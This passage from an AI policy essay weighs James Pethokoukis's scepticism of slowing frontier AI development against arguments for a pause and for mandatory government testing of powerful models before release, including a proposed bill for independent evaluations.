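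He added that he considers carbon pollution "a real problem", which weakens the comparison. If climate campaigners exaggerated a real problem, the sensible response was to ignore the exaggeration and deal with the pollution. Likewise, AI campaigners could be right that an amateur should not have Mythos even if they are wrong about extinction.

The comparison also leaves out many of the people who are worried. Three days earlier, Pethokoukis had published an essay on whether fear of self-improving AI might lead to a slowdown. In his summary of it, he mentioned a letter in which more than a thousand people from the AI industry asked Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier". People who build AI for a living are unlikely to oppose technological progress. They may have commercial motives, and Pethokoukis quoted an observer's warning that the public would hear the companies complaining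 that they didn't want to stop making money. But suspicion about commercial motives is different from the suspicion he raised on August 1.

Pethokoukis's choice of podcast guests is fairer to people who fear advanced AI than the comparison is. In 2025 he interviewed the philosopher Toby Ord on existential risk, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks on superintelligence and national security, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on AI's risks and rewards. He also interviewed the economist James Miller, under the title *Thoughts of a (rare) free-market AI doomer*. The interviews don't show that he agrees with his guests, but he plainly knows that some people fear advanced AI without disliking markets or growth.

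He favours continued AI progress, and in late July he gave five reasons for having doubted that government would do much to delay it:

- his experience of following social media regulation
- AI's "transformative upside"
- political polarization
- the Trump administration's inability to carry out a major governance effort
- competition with China

He didn't expect profit-seeking companies to slow down unless government took the lead. He recognized that they face a collective action problem. A company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, so even one that wants everybody to slow down has reason to keep going.

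Only AI's potential benefits and competition with China are relevant to whether a delay would be a mistake. The claim about the administration's competence seems inconsistent with what happened in June, when the administration got the most talked-about model in the world switched off in ninety minutes. Pethokoukis could rightly answer that stopping one company for a few weeks is much easier than holding back a whole industry for years.

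He was less certain than the list suggests. Warnings from chief executives and the backlash against data centres made him wonder whether a deliberate slowdown might happen after all. He noticed that forecasters on Metaculus and Kalshi kept pushing back their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, despite rapid progress. He suggested that they had perhaps been expecting "paced development" all along, but they could have moved their dates for other reasons, such as doubts about the remaining technical problems.

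Events that autumn mostly supported Pethokoukis's doubts about government. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI leaders called for a slowdown (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). Trump had opposed the idea by October 1, according to *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (Ossowski, 2026), an opinion column that approved of his position. Pethokoukis's tone hardened. The summary of his *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026) attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an "aversion to the risk and disruption" of market capitalism, and describes those calls as inevitable. In October he published *Whether Space or AI, the Perils of Playing It Safe* (2026), whose title strongly suggests that he sees danger in too much caution.

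People who want to slow AI development disagree about how far to go. In a post on November 30, Amodei described stopping or pausing it as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. That is close to Pethokoukis's own view. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he and his colleagues want an immediate pause, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. If China insisted on racing, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Arguments against a permanent ban do not address either position.

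### Testing before release

Someone who rejects all of these plans could still want the government to test a dangerous model before its release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Mike Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting to determine whether frontier models are safe to release. He accepts that catastrophes such as an AI-assisted bioweapon attack are still theoretical, but says the capabilities are already real, especially in hacking.

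The best argument for testing a model before release is that it gives people time to fix the flaws the model can find. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in the software that runs a town's water pumps. The software company needs three weeks to write a repair, and the water utility installs updates once a month. If the company gets the model two months before the public does, the utility can fix the pumps before launch. If the developer instead publishes a report card on launch day, the utility learns about the danger only when attackers get the model, even if the report card is completely accurate.

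Disclosure works well when harm builds slowly and someone can reverse it. For example, customers read that a product is unreliable and stop buying it, and the maker improves it. But hackers can break into a hospital's systems and steal patient records within hours, and no later correction will make those records private again.

Anthropic held Mythos back even though no law required it to, which is some evidence that responsible developers don't need such a law. Mandatory testing is aimed at developers who would have released the model in Anthropic's place.

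Test results may not stay accurate for long. Mowshowitz reported that Britain's AI Security Institute first examined an early Mythos Preview, then learned that a later version differed substantially in ability. A more serious worry is that officials could use the power to approve models to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the unexplained order arrived, which gives Pethokoukis a better argument against requiring federal approval than anything in the free part of his May essay.

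A bill drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would address part of that worry. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, independent organizations would test the most powerful models against a standard set by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with help from national security agencies and outside experts. The organizations would monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year. If they found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court.

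Officials would then have to make their case to a judge, which nobody had to do before Fable 5 went offline. This would work well for closed models because a court could still order a company to withdraw one after launch. For open-weight models, the testers would have to finish and the attorney general would have to go to court before the developer uploaded the files.
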